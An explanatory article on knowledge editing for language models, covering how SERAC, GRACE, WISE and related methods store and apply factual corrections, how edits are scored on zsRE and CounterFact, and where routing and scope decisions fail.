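# Memory-based and retrieval-based knowledge editing: how stored facts are applied to a language model and where this fails

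## Editing a model's knowledge without changing its weights

Knowledge editing means changing what a trained language model answers about a particular fact without retraining it. Some methods change part of the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The methods described here leave the weights unchanged, store corrections separately, and apply them when a question arrives.

Memory-based and retrieval-based editing exist because a language model has no table of facts that an engineer could edit. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (Singh, 2026) describes a fact as a pattern spread over billions of weights, and each of those weights also plays a part in thousands of unrelated facts. Further training on one correction can therefore disturb other answers, and training a whole new model is a very expensive way to change one fact.

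### An edit and its scope

Take a model whose training text dates from Boris Johnson's time as British prime minister. Rishi Sunak then takes office, and the model goes on answering "Boris Johnson". Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQUAKE*, write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and an edit as a replacement of the object:

(United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson → Rishi Sunak)

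The general form of an edit is $(s, r, o \to o^*)$. Zhong and colleagues found the edit about Britain's prime minister by comparing snapshots of the Wikidata knowledge base from April 2021 and April 2023. Britain has changed prime minister again since, so a working system would by now have had to replace the entry. The base model is the model that needs correcting, and the edit memory is the store that holds the edits outside that model's original weights.

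One entry in the memory is relevant to many questions. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) defines an edit's scope as the set of inputs whose correct answer changes because of the edit. Whether an input falls within the scope is easy to judge in some cases and hard in others.

| Kind of input | Question | Right answer before | Right answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
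| Easy in-scope | Who is Britain's prime minister? | Boris Johnson | Rishi Sunak |
| Hard in-scope | Who is married to the British prime minister? | Carrie Johnson | Akshata Murty |
| Easy out-of-scope | What continent is Mount Whillans on? | Antarctica | Antarctica |
| Hard out-of-scope | Who was British prime minister in 1942? | Winston Churchill | Winston Churchill |

Most of the difficulty in knowledge editing comes from questions whose wording is a poor guide to whether the edit applies. The question about 1942 repeats the edit almost word for word, yet its answer should stay the same. The answer to the question about the marriage appears nowhere in the edit, so a system has to combine the edit with another fact to find it. A comparison of wording alone would probably rate the 1942 question as the closer match, even though the edit applies only to the marriage question.

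The scope of an edit, meaning the set of inputs whose answers it should change, is not always clear even to a person. If an edit records that Boris Johnson is no longer prime minister, it is unclear whether the answer to "Is Boris Johnson a member of parliament?" should also change, since a prime minister can leave office and remain a member. Mitchell and colleagues accept that the correct scope may be ambiguous, and they define it by giving examples, for each edit, of inputs whose answers should change and inputs whose answers should not. When a memory holds several edits, its scope is the union of their scopes.

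### What an external memory has to settle

For every question, a system with an edit memory must determine whether a stored edit applies, which one, and how it changes the answer. Each step can fail separately. If the system wrongly applies the prime minister edit to the 1942 question, it names Sunak as Britain's wartime leader. If the memory also holds an edit for the head of state (Elizabeth II → Charles III), the system may retrieve the prime minister edit when asked who heads the British state. It can also retrieve the right edit but still answer "Rishi Sunak" when asked who is married to the prime minister.

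A search for the closest edit can't also determine whether that edit applies because, as Singh notes, retrieval always returns something. Even the Mount Whillans question has a nearest neighbour in the memory.

Researchers have proposed four main ways to make these decisions:

- In SERAC, the system of Mitchell and colleagues, a trained classifier decides whether an edit applies, and a second model writes the answer if it does.
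- GRACE and WISE, from 2023 and 2024, place a gate inside the network, where it acts on the model's internal activations.
- Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, introduced IKE, which puts the edit in the prompt with worked examples and leaves the judgement to the base model.
- MeLLo, which Zhong and colleagues proposed, has the model split a question into steps and check each tentative answer against the memory.

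### Weight editing

The main alternative changes existing parameters so that the model itself states the new fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) traced the recall of facts largely to feed-forward layers in the middle of the network, as the model processes the end of the subject's name. The paper's method, ROME, treats one such layer's matrix $W$ as a store of key–value pairs. It computes a key $k_*$ for the subject and a value $v_*$ that makes the model produce the new object, then finds the altered matrix $\hat{W}$ that satisfies $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ exactly while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible. ROME inserts one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT, tested with up to 10,000 edits in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), spreads the change over several layers. According to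 *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024), the main difference between the two objectives is that MEMIT replaces the exact constraint with a least-squares fit, which allows a direct solution for a whole batch of edits.

### How researchers measure an edit

Mitchell and colleagues score an edit $z_e$ with two averages. Write $f_{base}$ for the base model and $f_e$ for the edited system, $I(z_e)$ for a set of in-scope inputs with their new correct answers, and $O(z_e)$ for a set of out-of-scope inputs. Edit success (ES) and drawdown (DD) are then

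$$\mathrm{ES}(z_e) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in I(z_e)}\; \mathbb{1}\{f_e(x) = y\}$$

$$\mathrm{DD}(z_e) = \mathbb{E}_{x\in O(z_e)}\; \mathbb{1}\{f_e(x) \neq f_{base}(x)\}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise. Edit success is therefore the share of in-scope questions that get the new answer, and drawdown (DD) is the share of out-of-scope questions whose answer changed. A perfect editor scores 1 on edit success and 0 on drawdown. Locality, which some papers call specificity, is $1 - \mathrm{DD}$. Drawdown and locality compare the edited system with the base model, not with the truth. If the base model wrongly places Mount Whillans in Asia, an unrelated edit with perfect locality does not correct that mistake.

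Generalisation measures whether an edit still works when the edited question is rephrased. In *Editing Large Language Models*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023) report it separately from reliability, which is success on the edit's exact wording (other papers call this efficacy). The two scores can differ widely. When they used MEMIT to edit GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the edited model scored 99.9% on the original wording of one test set and 73.1% on the rephrasings.

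The same paper introduced portability, because rephrasings often change only a few words. Portability measures whether the system can use the edited fact in further reasoning. Yao and colleagues test it by swapping the subject for an alias ("Who leads the government of Great Britain?"), by reversing the relation ("Which country does Rishi Sunak lead?") and by adding one step ("Who is married to the British prime minister?"). All of these inputs are in scope under Mitchell and colleagues' definition, so they could also count towards edit success. Papers differ on whether to count them, so two "edit success" figures may be based on questions of very different difficulty.

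### zsRE and CounterFact

Most of the results in this literature come from two datasets. One is zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), a question-answering dataset from 2017 that researchers later adapted for editing. Each record contains a question with the answer to insert, a rephrasing of the question, and a randomly drawn unrelated question to test locality. Random questions are nearly always easy out-of-scope inputs, so the locality score hardly varies. When Meng and colleagues applied seven editors to GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), all seven scored between 23.2% and 24.9% on locality, compared with 24.2% for the unedited model.

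CounterFact was built as a harder test of knowledge editing. Each of its 21,919 records asks an editor to make the model state something false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is outside Paris. The unedited model gives such statements a low probability, so it cannot succeed by relying on what it has already learned. Each record also includes rephrasings and about ten neighbourhood prompts, which ask the same thing about other subjects that share the old answer, such as where the Louvre is. The edit should leave those answers unchanged. Neighbourhood scores on GPT-2 XL varied widely between editors, from 5.5% to 75.4%, compared with 78.1% for the unedited model. These prompts vary the subject but keep the relation, so they don't test whether an edit affects other facts about the same subject, such as who designed the Eiffel Tower.

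CounterFact combines three percentages into one score: efficacy on the edit's own wording (which the dataset also abbreviates as ES), success on paraphrases (PS) and success on neighbourhood prompts (NS). It takes their harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\mathrm{ES}} + \dfrac{1}{\mathrm{PS}} + \dfrac{1}{\mathrm{NS}}}$$

The harmonic mean is useful here because it stays close to the lowest score. A system that answered "Rome" to every question about a location would score well on the edit and its paraphrases but poorly on facts that should not change. Plain fine-tuning of GPT-J came close to this, scoring 100%, 96.6% and 10.3% on the three measures. The ordinary average of those scores is 69%, while the harmonic mean is 25.5%.

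An editor can also fail in the opposite way, by leaving the model almost unchanged. In their MEMIT experiments, Meng and colleagues gave 10,000 edits to MEND, a weight editor that relies on a trained auxiliary network. Efficacy was 15.7%, against 15.2% with no editing. The neighbourhood score was high, at 83.0%, because the model had barely changed, and the combined score was 23.1.

### Comparing two answers, or reading what the model writes

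The three CounterFact percentages do not require the model to write anything. For the edit and its paraphrases, the test counts a success when the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one:

$$P(o^* \mid \text{prompt}) > P(o \mid \text{prompt})$$

An edit counts as successful if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, even if both are unlikely. If an edited model gives "Rishi Sunak" a probability of 2% and "Boris Johnson" 1%, the edit passes, although the model would most likely write something else. For neighbourhood prompts, the original answer must be more probable than the new one. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, point out that this only detects a shift towards the one alternative under test. If an edit changes the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome and the model starts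 to place the Louvre in London, the Louvre prompt still passes as long as Paris is more probable than Rome.

Tests on zsRE commonly use teacher forcing, in which the tester feeds the model the reference answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and counts how often its top guess for the next token is right. If the reference answer is "Rishi Sunak", a model that would have answered "Boris Johnson" misses "Rishi" but may well guess "Sunak" once it is given "Rishi". It then gets half marks for an answer it would never have given. Liu and colleagues measured this effect by putting 2,000 of zsRE's locality questions to an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model's own answers agreed with the dataset's on only about a third of the questions, yet it still scored 37.6% on the rest under teacher forcing. Locality tests usually use the dataset's answers as their reference, so their scores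 partly measure something unrelated to the edit.

The alternative is to let the model write until it stops on its own and then judge the whole text. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) rescored six editors this way on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Another language model was the judge. Average success on the edited questions fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact. Their test prompts also included task instructions, so not all of the drop comes from free generation.

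In a controlled comparison on Llama-3-8B by Yang and colleagues, the judge accepted 95.4% of answers from models edited with ROME when the text was cut off at the length of the correct answer, but 47.8% when the model ran on to its natural end. The edited models tended to give the right answer and then add something wrong. One gave the target answer "April 1st" for the end of April Fools' Day, then said that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. The comparison covered weight editors, GRACE and WISE, but not methods that work through the prompt, so it doesn't directly show how far scores would fall for IKE or MeLLo.

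Free generation is much closer to what a user sees, so it deserves more weight when the two kinds of score disagree. Its score still depends on how the tester judges the text. Singh counts an answer as correct if the expected string occurs anywhere in it, so the April Fools' answer would pass and a refusal is marked wrong. On one dataset with noisy evidence, Singh's larger model refused 46.9% of the time and the smaller one 29.4%. The larger model scored 4.4 points lower, even though it was more accurate when it did answer.

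## A classifier decides and a second model answers: SERAC

SERAC adds two smaller trained networks to the base model. A scope classifier estimates whether a question is within the scope of any stored edit, and a counterfactual model answers the questions that are, as if the edit were true. All other questions go to the base model, which never receives the edits. The name is short for Semi-Parametric Editing with a Retrieval-Augmented Counterfactual Model. "Semi-parametric" means that part of the system's knowledge is stored as text and part in weights.

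### Separating when an answer changes from how it changes

SERAC's main competitors in 2022 were gradient-based editors such as MEND. MEND computes the gradient for the edited question, which gives the direction to move each weight to make the new answer more likely. A trained network then turns that gradient into a weight change. This single change determines both the new answer and, implicitly, which other questions the edit affects.

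Mitchell and colleagues argue that a gradient carries too little information to determine which other answers an edit should change. They cite evidence that a network can rely on different weights for different inputs. If so, the gradient for "Who is the UK prime minister?" may contain little about the weights used to answer "Where is Rishi Sunak prime minister?", although the first answer implies the second. The text of the edit names both the person and the office, so a network that receives the edit and the question as text has much more information.

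Several edits to the same weights can interfere with each other. The split should also prevent this, because SERAC scores each stored edit separately and uses at most one for any question. It doesn't need access to the base model's weights or gradients, so one trained editor can serve several base models.

Mitchell and colleagues train SERAC's counterfactual model only on questions whose answer depends on the edit supplied with them, so training never rewards the model for ignoring the edit. A simpler design would keep the classifier and paste the retrieved edit into the base model's prompt, but they object that models sometimes ignore retrieved text.

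The point about gradients remains a hypothesis because the experiments compare whole systems and don't test it separately. The need for a second answering model is easier to check because Mitchell and colleagues also tested a version without one.

### From a question to an answer

Write $z_e^i$ for the $i$-th stored edit, $x'$ for the new question, $g_\phi$ for the scope classifier and $h_\psi$ for the counterfactual model. The classifier gives every stored edit a score between 0 and 1, and SERAC keeps the highest:

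$$i^* = \arg\max_i \, g_\phi(z_e^i, x'), \qquad \beta = g_\phi(z_e^{i^*}, x')$$

The best score $\beta$ then determines which model answers:

$$\tilde{f}(x') = \begin{cases} f_{base}(x') & \text{if } \beta < 0.5 \\ h_\psi(z_e^{i^*}, x') & \text{if } \beta \geq 0.5 \end{cases}$$

If the memory is empty, the base model answers everything. Suppose instead that it holds three edits, and that the classifier produces these (invented) scores for two questions:

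| Stored edit | Is Boris Johnson the British prime minister? | Who was British prime minister in 1942? |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the UK prime minister? Rishi Sunak | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| Who is the UK head of state? Charles III | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Where does Messi play? Paris Saint-Germain | 0.01 | 0.01 |

For the question about Johnson, the best score is 0.93. SERAC joins the first edit to the question and passes both to the counterfactual model, which should answer "No". The edit doesn't contain that word, so a system that returned the stored answer would get this wrong. For the question about 1942, the best score is 0.41, so the base model answers "Winston Churchill", as it did before the edit.

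A slightly worse classifier might have scored the 1942 question at 0.55, and SERAC has no later step to discard a wrongly retrieved edit. In their conference talk, Mitchell and colleagues said that existing editors fail near the boundary of an edit's scope, where questions such as "Who is the UK deputy PM?" fall just outside it.

SERAC can route a question correctly and still fail to answer it correctly. To say who is married to the prime minister, the counterfactual model must supply the name of Sunak's wife from its own weights. Once SERAC has routed a question to the counterfactual model, it doesn't use the base model, even if the base model could have supplied the missing fact.

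### Training the two networks

SERAC trains on the in-scope and out-of-scope examples that define each edit's scope. The classifier learns to score in-scope pairs near 1 and out-of-scope pairs near 0. Its loss is the binary cross-entropy, averaged over the training set:

$$\ell(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log g_\phi(z_e, x_{in}) + \log\left(1 - g_\phi(z_e, x_{out})\right)\right]$$

In the invented example, the score of 0.93 on an in-scope question would add about 0.07 to the loss. The score of 0.41 on an out-of-scope question would add about 0.53, so training would lower that score further even though it already sends the question to the right model.

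The counterfactual model has its own loss, and Mitchell and colleagues train it entirely separately:

$$\ell(\psi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\psi(y_{in} \mid z_e, x_{in})\right]$$

Here $p_\psi(y_{in} \mid z_e, x_{in})$ is the probability that the counterfactual model assigns to the correct new answer, given the edit and the question. The loss includes no out-of-scope questions, so the model isn't trained to leave answers unchanged and depends entirely on the classifier to filter those questions out.

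The in-scope examples come from automatic rephrasing, such as translating a question into another language and back, and from rules that generate implied questions. The easy out-of-scope examples are random questions from the dataset. To find hard ones, Mitchell and colleagues used an off-the-shelf sentence-embedding model to rank questions by similarity to the edited one. They skipped the closest 50, which might be rephrasings, and sampled from the next 50. This also discards any out-of-scope questions among the closest 50, which would have been the hardest.

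### Embeddings and cross-attention

Mitchell and colleagues built the classifier in two ways. The cheaper one converts the edit and the question separately into vectors of fixed length (embeddings) and measures the distance between them. With $E(\cdot)$ for the embedding,

$$\log g_\phi(z_e, x') = -\left\lVert E(z_e) - E(x') \right\rVert^2$$

A score of at least 0.5 therefore means a squared distance of at most $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The system can compute the edits' embeddings in advance, so a new question needs only one encoder pass and a search for the nearest stored vector.

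The alternative is cross-attention, which processes the edit and the question together so that the network can relate each word of one to each word of the other. This is more accurate but slower, because every new question requires a separate pass for every stored edit.

An embedding model compresses each sentence into a fixed-length vector before comparing them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that these vectors may not reliably preserve small differences, such as whether a sentence says there have been 105,000 or 111,000 coronavirus deaths in the United States. A cross-attention classifier can compare the two figures directly.

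"Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale" tests the embedding and cross-attention classifiers on a hard question-answering task and on a fact-checking task with many quantities. With both classifiers built on DistilBERT, a compact language model, switching from embeddings to cross-attention raised edit success from 0.921 to 0.983 on question answering and reduced drawdown from 0.029 to 0.009. On fact-checking, edit success rose only from 0.792 to 0.831, but drawdown fell from 0.247 to 0.074. Replacing DistilBERT with the larger BERT-base had much less effect, and the embedding classifier's fact-checking scores didn't change.

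### Four tasks and five other editors

The basic task, QA, uses zsRE with random out-of-scope questions. The base model is T5-large, with 770 million parameters, fine-tuned to answer questions.

QA-hard keeps the same edits but adds questions whose answers follow from the edit, true-or-false questions, and questions that look similar but fall outside the edit's scope. For example, one edit changes the class of the ship USS Lawrence to "Gearing-class destroyer". The model has to reject the statement that the Lawrence is a Paulding-class destroyer. Its answer about a different ship, USS Sumner, should stay the same.

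The fact-checking task, FC, uses VitaminC, a collection of more than 400,000 claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia revisions, mostly made in early 2020. The evidence serves as the edit. For example, one piece of evidence reports 50 confirmed coronavirus cases in Idaho by March 23, which supports the claim that the state had fewer than 70 before March 24. Claims that the evidence neither supports nor refutes are hard out-of-scope inputs. The paper's text appears to swap the labels for refuted and unsettled claims, but its formula makes sense only if the unsettled claims are the out-of-scope ones. The base model is a BERT-base fact-checker trained on Wikipedia text from 2017, before the pandemic.

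In ConvSent, edits change opinions instead of facts. Each edit names one of 15,989 topics and a sentiment, such as "Topic: bananas. Sentiment: negative". The base model is BlenderBot, a 90-million-parameter chatbot. After the banana edit, its replies changed from expressing love for bananas to complaining that they were too sweet.

No single correct reply exists here, so Mitchell and colleagues use prepared replies with the right and the wrong sentiment. Let $l_e^+$ and $l_e^-$ be the average log-likelihood per token that the edited system gives to each set, and $l_{base}^+$ the base model's figure for the right set. Edit success is then

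$$\mathrm{ES}_{sent} = \sigma\left(l_e^+ - l_e^-\right)\cdot \min\left(1,\, \exp\left(l_e^+ - l_{base}^+\right)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first factor rewards the right sentiment and the second penalises drifting off the topic. An unedited model that found both sentiments equally likely would score 0.5. Drawdown on this task is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the edited system's output probabilities move from the base model's, so it can exceed 1.

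SERAC was compared with MEND, plain fine-tuning and three other methods. ENN (editable neural networks) trains the base model beforehand so that it can be edited quickly later. A lookup method stores the base model's internal state for each edited question and returns the stored answer whenever a new question produces a similar state. The third, retrieve-and-prompt, uses SERAC's classifier but gives the retrieved edit to the base model rather than to a counterfactual model. Each editor applied ten edits at once, or five on ConvSent because its long dialogues took more memory.

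| Task | Measure | Fine-tuning | Lookup | MEND | ENN | Retrieve-and-prompt | SERAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA | Edit success | 0.572 | 0.944 | 0.823 | 0.786 | 0.487 | 0.986 |
| QA | Drawdown | 0.054 | 0.051 | 0.187 | 0.354 | 0.030 | 0.009 |
| QA-hard | Edit success | 0.321 | 0.515 | 0.478 | 0.509 | 0.278 | 0.913 |
| QA-hard | Drawdown | 0.109 | 0.132 | 0.255 | 0.453 | 0.027 | 0.028 |
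| FC | Edit success | 0.601 | 0.565 | 0.598 | 0.594 | 0.627 | 0.877 |
| FC | Drawdown | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.042 | 0.010 | 0.051 |
| ConvSent | Edit success | – | – | 0.494 | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.991 |
| ConvSent | Drawdown | – | – | 2.149 | 3.546 | 0 | 0 |

Simple lookup nearly matched SERAC on QA, where most in-scope questions are rephrasings and the stored answer is correct. Lookup's score fell to 0.515 on QA-hard, where many questions have a different answer from the edit. On fact-checking, every editor except SERAC stayed close to chance. SERAC had the highest drawdown on that task, but the drawdown was small compared with the gain in edit success. On ConvSent, the other editors scored almost exactly 0.5, the score of a model with no preference.

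Retrieve-and-prompt is the most informative comparison, since it differs from SERAC only in which model answers. On QA-hard, the base model with the edit in its prompt scored 0.278, and the counterfactual model scored 0.913. Unlike the base model, the counterfactual model had been trained on how to use an edit. Size can't explain the gap, because the counterfactual model for question answering was T5-small, a much smaller relative of the base model, and for fact-checking and dialogue it had the same architecture and size as the base model.

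These base models had not been trained to answer from an edit in the prompt, so the comparison is strong evidence about 2022 models but weak evidence about later ones. In *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, Jung, Lee and Lim (2026) combined a similar classifier with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which answered about 90% of edited zsRE questions correctly from the prompt alone.

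### Where SERAC's errors come from

Because SERAC has separate parts, Mitchell and colleagues could measure their accuracy separately:

| Inputs | QA-hard: classifier | QA-hard: counterfactual model | FC: classifier | FC: counterfactual model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy in-scope | 0.985 | 0.996 | 0.909 (easy and hard together) | 0.875 (easy and hard together) |
| Hard in-scope | 0.855 | 0.987 | – | – |
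| Easy out-of-scope | 0.996 | 0.123 | 0.993 | – |
| Hard out-of-scope | 0.967 | 0.042 | 0.706 | – |

Out of 1,000 hard in-scope questions from QA-hard, the classifier would wrongly send about 145 to the base model. If the counterfactual model kept its usual accuracy on the other 855, it would get about 11 wrong. More than nine in ten of the failures would therefore be classifier errors, which supports Mitchell and colleagues' conclusion that deciding whether an edit applies is harder than working out what follows from it.

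On fact-checking, the classifier is the bottleneck for hard out-of-scope claims, since it wrongly applies an edit to 29% of them. For in-scope claims, the counterfactual model is slightly less accurate than the classifier and would still get about one claim in eight wrong even if the classifier were perfect.

Routing errors also greatly reduce accuracy. When the counterfactual model received hard out-of-scope questions from QA-hard, it answered only 4.2% correctly. The good overall results depend on the classifier sending almost none of these questions to that model.

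QA-hard may overstate the classifier's accuracy, because its similar-looking questions can concern a different subject, as with the two ships, and a classifier can reject those by checking the name. In *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also tested unrelated questions about the same subject, after training SERAC on zsRE and storing 1,024 edits from CounterFact. SERAC preserved 89.3% of answers about neighbouring subjects but only 33.1% of answers to unrelated questions about the edited subject. Adding similar questions as negative examples in training raised the second figure to 63.4%, so the original training data caused part of the problem.

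The same team rewrote 512 edits as questions of the form "Is it true that …?", and SERAC got every one wrong. Asked whether it was true that Boris Johnson was prime minister, it answered "Boris Johnson". Chen, Zhang and colleagues blame the small counterfactual model, which they think had overfitted to its training questions. Their paper proposes a competing editor, and they deliberately tested SERAC on a dataset it hadn't trained on, using the weaker embedding classifier. The results show how badly SERAC can transfer to new kinds of question, but they don't contradict its high scores on the kinds it trained on.

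Later systems have kept the classifier but changed the model that answers. Jung and colleagues' system first retrieves the five closest edits, then filters them with a cross-attention classifier that uses SERAC's loss and 0.5 threshold. The base model answers from the edits that remain, with a decoding step that makes the old answer less likely. Removing the classifier lowered locality on zsRE from 99.7% to 46.1% and success on the edited questions from 95.4% to 89.0%.

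Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Real-time Knowledge Editing*, found an even larger effect with a Llama model of the same size. In their system, the original model answers a question if a trained filter rejects all the retrieved edits. Otherwise, the system switches on a small set of extra weights trained to use edits, so the second model is an adapted copy of the base model. On a dataset of Chinese official statistics, removing the filter cut locality on questions close to the edits from 100% to 5.4%. On company accounts, locality was only 62.5% even with the filter, and Tang and colleagues state that their method depends heavily on the filter's quality.

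Both experiments show that large models still need some way to filter out irrelevant edits. They compare a trained filter with no filter, so they don't show whether a base model could do the filtering itself. This is also hard to test because, according to Singh, several common benchmarks give no credit for rejecting an edit.

### Many edits, other base models and running costs

Mitchell and colleagues trained SERAC, MEND and ENN with either one or ten edits at a time and tested them with up to 75 on the easier QA task. SERAC's performance barely changed. With 75 edits, the share of out-of-scope answers that MEND and ENN altered was larger than the share of in-scope answers they got right. SERAC also gives the same result whether the edits arrive together or one after another, because the memory holds the same entries in both cases.

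Seventy-five edits is a small memory. SERAC routes each question by the highest score over all stored edits, so each new edit adds another chance of a false match. If every unrelated edit had a 0.1% chance of scoring above 0.5 on a given question, independently of the others, 75 edits would produce a false match on about 7% of questions and 1,000 edits on about 63%. Real scores are not independent. Most false matches probably come from a few edits on similar subjects, so actual errors should grow more slowly. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested editors on *UniEdit*, a benchmark with 311,142 edits from 25 fields of knowledge, and found that SERAC and GRACE were the most robust as edits accumulated.

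To test reuse, Mitchell and colleagues attached already trained editors to T5 models of other sizes. Edit success stayed above 0.99 on QA, with drawdown below 0.01, and above 0.92 on QA-hard, with drawdown below 0.03. The stable edit success follows almost directly from the design, since the base model doesn't help answer questions that the classifier marks as in scope. Reuse is still useful in practice, because the competing editors had to be trained again for each new base model.

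The UniEdit experiments used a much larger mismatch in size, pairing Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, with a counterfactual model of only 125 million. SERAC averaged 89.0 over reliability, generalisation and locality, the best of the seven editors but only a point above IKE's 88.0. IKE, in which Llama itself answers from the prompt, did better on generalisation (89.5 against 83.7), while SERAC did better on reliability and locality. The scoring was lenient, because for most generalisation and locality questions each correct token only had to be among the model's top five predictions.

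SERAC's extra cost depends mainly on the classifier. Mitchell and colleagues measured one pass through the system with ten edits in memory:

| Task | Base model alone | SERAC, out-of-scope input | SERAC, in-scope input |
|---|---|---|---|
| QA | 87 ms, 2.96 GB | 92 ms, 3.47 GB | 31 ms, 3.46 GB |
| FC | 7 ms, 0.44 GB | 19 ms, 1.18 GB | 19 ms, 1.18 GB |
| ConvSent | 182 ms, 0.38 GB | 183 ms, 1.00 GB | 185 ms, 1.01 GB |

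On QA, in-scope questions took about a third of the usual time because the small counterfactual model replaced the large base model. Fact-checking took nearly three times as long as usual because its classifier used cross-attention, and the slowdown should grow with every stored edit. Most of the added memory holds the weights of the two extra networks. Each edit takes about 3 kilobytes, so a million would fit in about 3 gigabytes.

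### The limits Mitchell and colleagues state

SERAC needs a dataset of training edits before it can apply a correction. When Chen, Wang and colleagues trained it on one field at a time, it did best on that field and related ones. Training on chemistry, for example, helped with biology. Generalisation was much lower overall than after training on all 25 fields, whereas locality varied little with the choice of field. An organisation that wants to correct a model's knowledge of a specialised subject may therefore have to write training edits for that subject first. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that some settings may need larger networks that need more computation than the ones they used.

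"Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale" also warns that model editors could be misused. In one ConvSent example, the unedited chatbot was almost always hostile to vaccines, and a single edit made it consistently favourable. The same technique could make a chatbot repeat a government's propaganda, and someone could apply a trained editor to a newly released dialogue model with almost no extra work.

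The memory also grows without bound if edits keep arriving. Storage is cheap, so the more pressing problems are the time spent searching and the growing number of possible false matches. Mitchell and colleagues suggest periodic distillation, though they didn't test it. An engineer would train a copy of the base model to reproduce the answers of the whole SERAC system, and then empty the memory. This would limit the memory's size, but the edits would now be in the new model's weights, so an engineer could no longer remove a single edit by deleting its entry.

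## Gates inside the network: GRACE, WISE and their successors

SERAC's classifier uses the text of a question to determine whether a stored edit applies. GRACE, WISE and their successors instead use the base model's activations, the vectors that each layer passes to the next. They store edits as extra parameters attached to one layer.

A model that can answer both "Who is the UK prime minister?" and "Who leads the British government?" probably represents the two questions similarly in its activations, so a gate that compares activations might recognise rewordings without a separate classifier. GRACE needs only the question and its corrected answer, not a dataset of training edits like SERAC's. The base model still writes the answer, which avoids the weaknesses of a small second model. The approach depends on whether activations group questions by the fact they concern, and that has varied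 a lot between models.

### GRACE: a radius around each edit

*Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) presents an editor designed for corrections that arrive one at a time while a model is in use. The editor attaches a codebook to one layer, $l$. Each entry has a key $k_i$, a value $v_i$ and a radius $\epsilon_i$. The key is the activation that entered the layer when the model read the edited question. The value can replace the layer's output if a new question's activation at that layer falls within the radius of the key.

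For a new question with activation $h^{l-1}$, GRACE finds the nearest key by Euclidean distance $d$ and then chooses the layer's output:

$$i_* = \arg\min_i d(h^{l-1}, k_i), \qquad h^l = \begin{cases} v_{i_*} & \text{if } d(h^{l-1}, k_{i_*}) < \epsilon_{i_*} \\ f^l(h^{l-1}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $f^l$ is the original layer. If the question's activation falls within the radius, the later layers receive the stored value and turn it into the new answer. Otherwise the model runs as it did before editing. A transformer has a separate activation for each token, and in GPT-style models GRACE compares and replaces only the activation at the last token of the prompt.

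When a new edit arrives, GRACE measures the distance $d_{min}$ from its activation to the nearest existing key. Every new entry starts with the same radius, $\epsilon_{init}$, which the engineer chooses. The next step depends on whether the new entry's region would overlap the old one's:

- If $d_{min} > \epsilon_i + \epsilon_{init}$, the regions don't overlap, and GRACE adds a new entry.
- If they overlap and both edits have the same answer, GRACE keeps the old entry and widens its radius to $\epsilon_i + \epsilon_{init}$.
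- If they overlap and the answers differ, GRACE adds a new entry and sets both radii to $d_{min}/2$.

For each new entry, 100 steps of gradient descent adjust the value until the model gives the desired answer.

Suppose the initial radius is 1 and the codebook holds the prime minister edit. An edit for the head of state (Charles III) is then added, with its key 0.6 away, so both radii shrink to 0.3. A rewording such as "Who leads the British government?", at a hypothetical distance of 0.5 from the prime minister key, used to trigger the prime minister edit. It now falls outside that edit's radius, so the model answers "Boris Johnson" again.

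The original tests of GRACE used small models. Hartvigsen and colleagues used it to apply 1,000 zsRE edits to a 60-million-parameter T5, which then scored 0.96 on the edits (on F1, a measure of word overlap with the right answer) and 0.69 on its original test questions, against 0.72 before editing. Repeated fine-tuning scored 0.82 on the edits and 0.56 on the original questions. GRACE's codebook needed only 137 entries, because nearby questions with the same answer share one. On GPT-2 XL, the edits replaced 1,392 sentences in machine-written biographies with the true ones from Wikipedia. The codebook grew to 1,341 entries because almost every sentence was unique.

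Hartvigsen and colleagues also compared initial radii over 3,000 edits and tested rewordings that GRACE had never received. A small initial radius (0.1) preserved the original test scores best, but most edits needed their own key and fewer rewordings triggered them. A large radius (3.0) had the opposite effect. GRACE worked well in the second and fourth blocks of T5 but barely generalised in the sixth.

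An engineer can inspect the codebook and undo an edit by deleting its entry. Searching the codebook made T5 about a third slower, and the slowdown stayed flat up to roughly 4,500 entries. Hartvigsen and colleagues list as a limitation that an edit does not update the facts it implies. For example, if an edit changes the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to COVID, the model's answer about the second-to-last pandemic does not change.

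### The same gate on a 7-billion-parameter model

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, applied GRACE to LLaMA-2-7B and got a much worse result. After 1,000 zsRE edits, GRACE had perfect locality and scored 0.93 on the edited questions, but it scored only 0.08 on rewordings of them.

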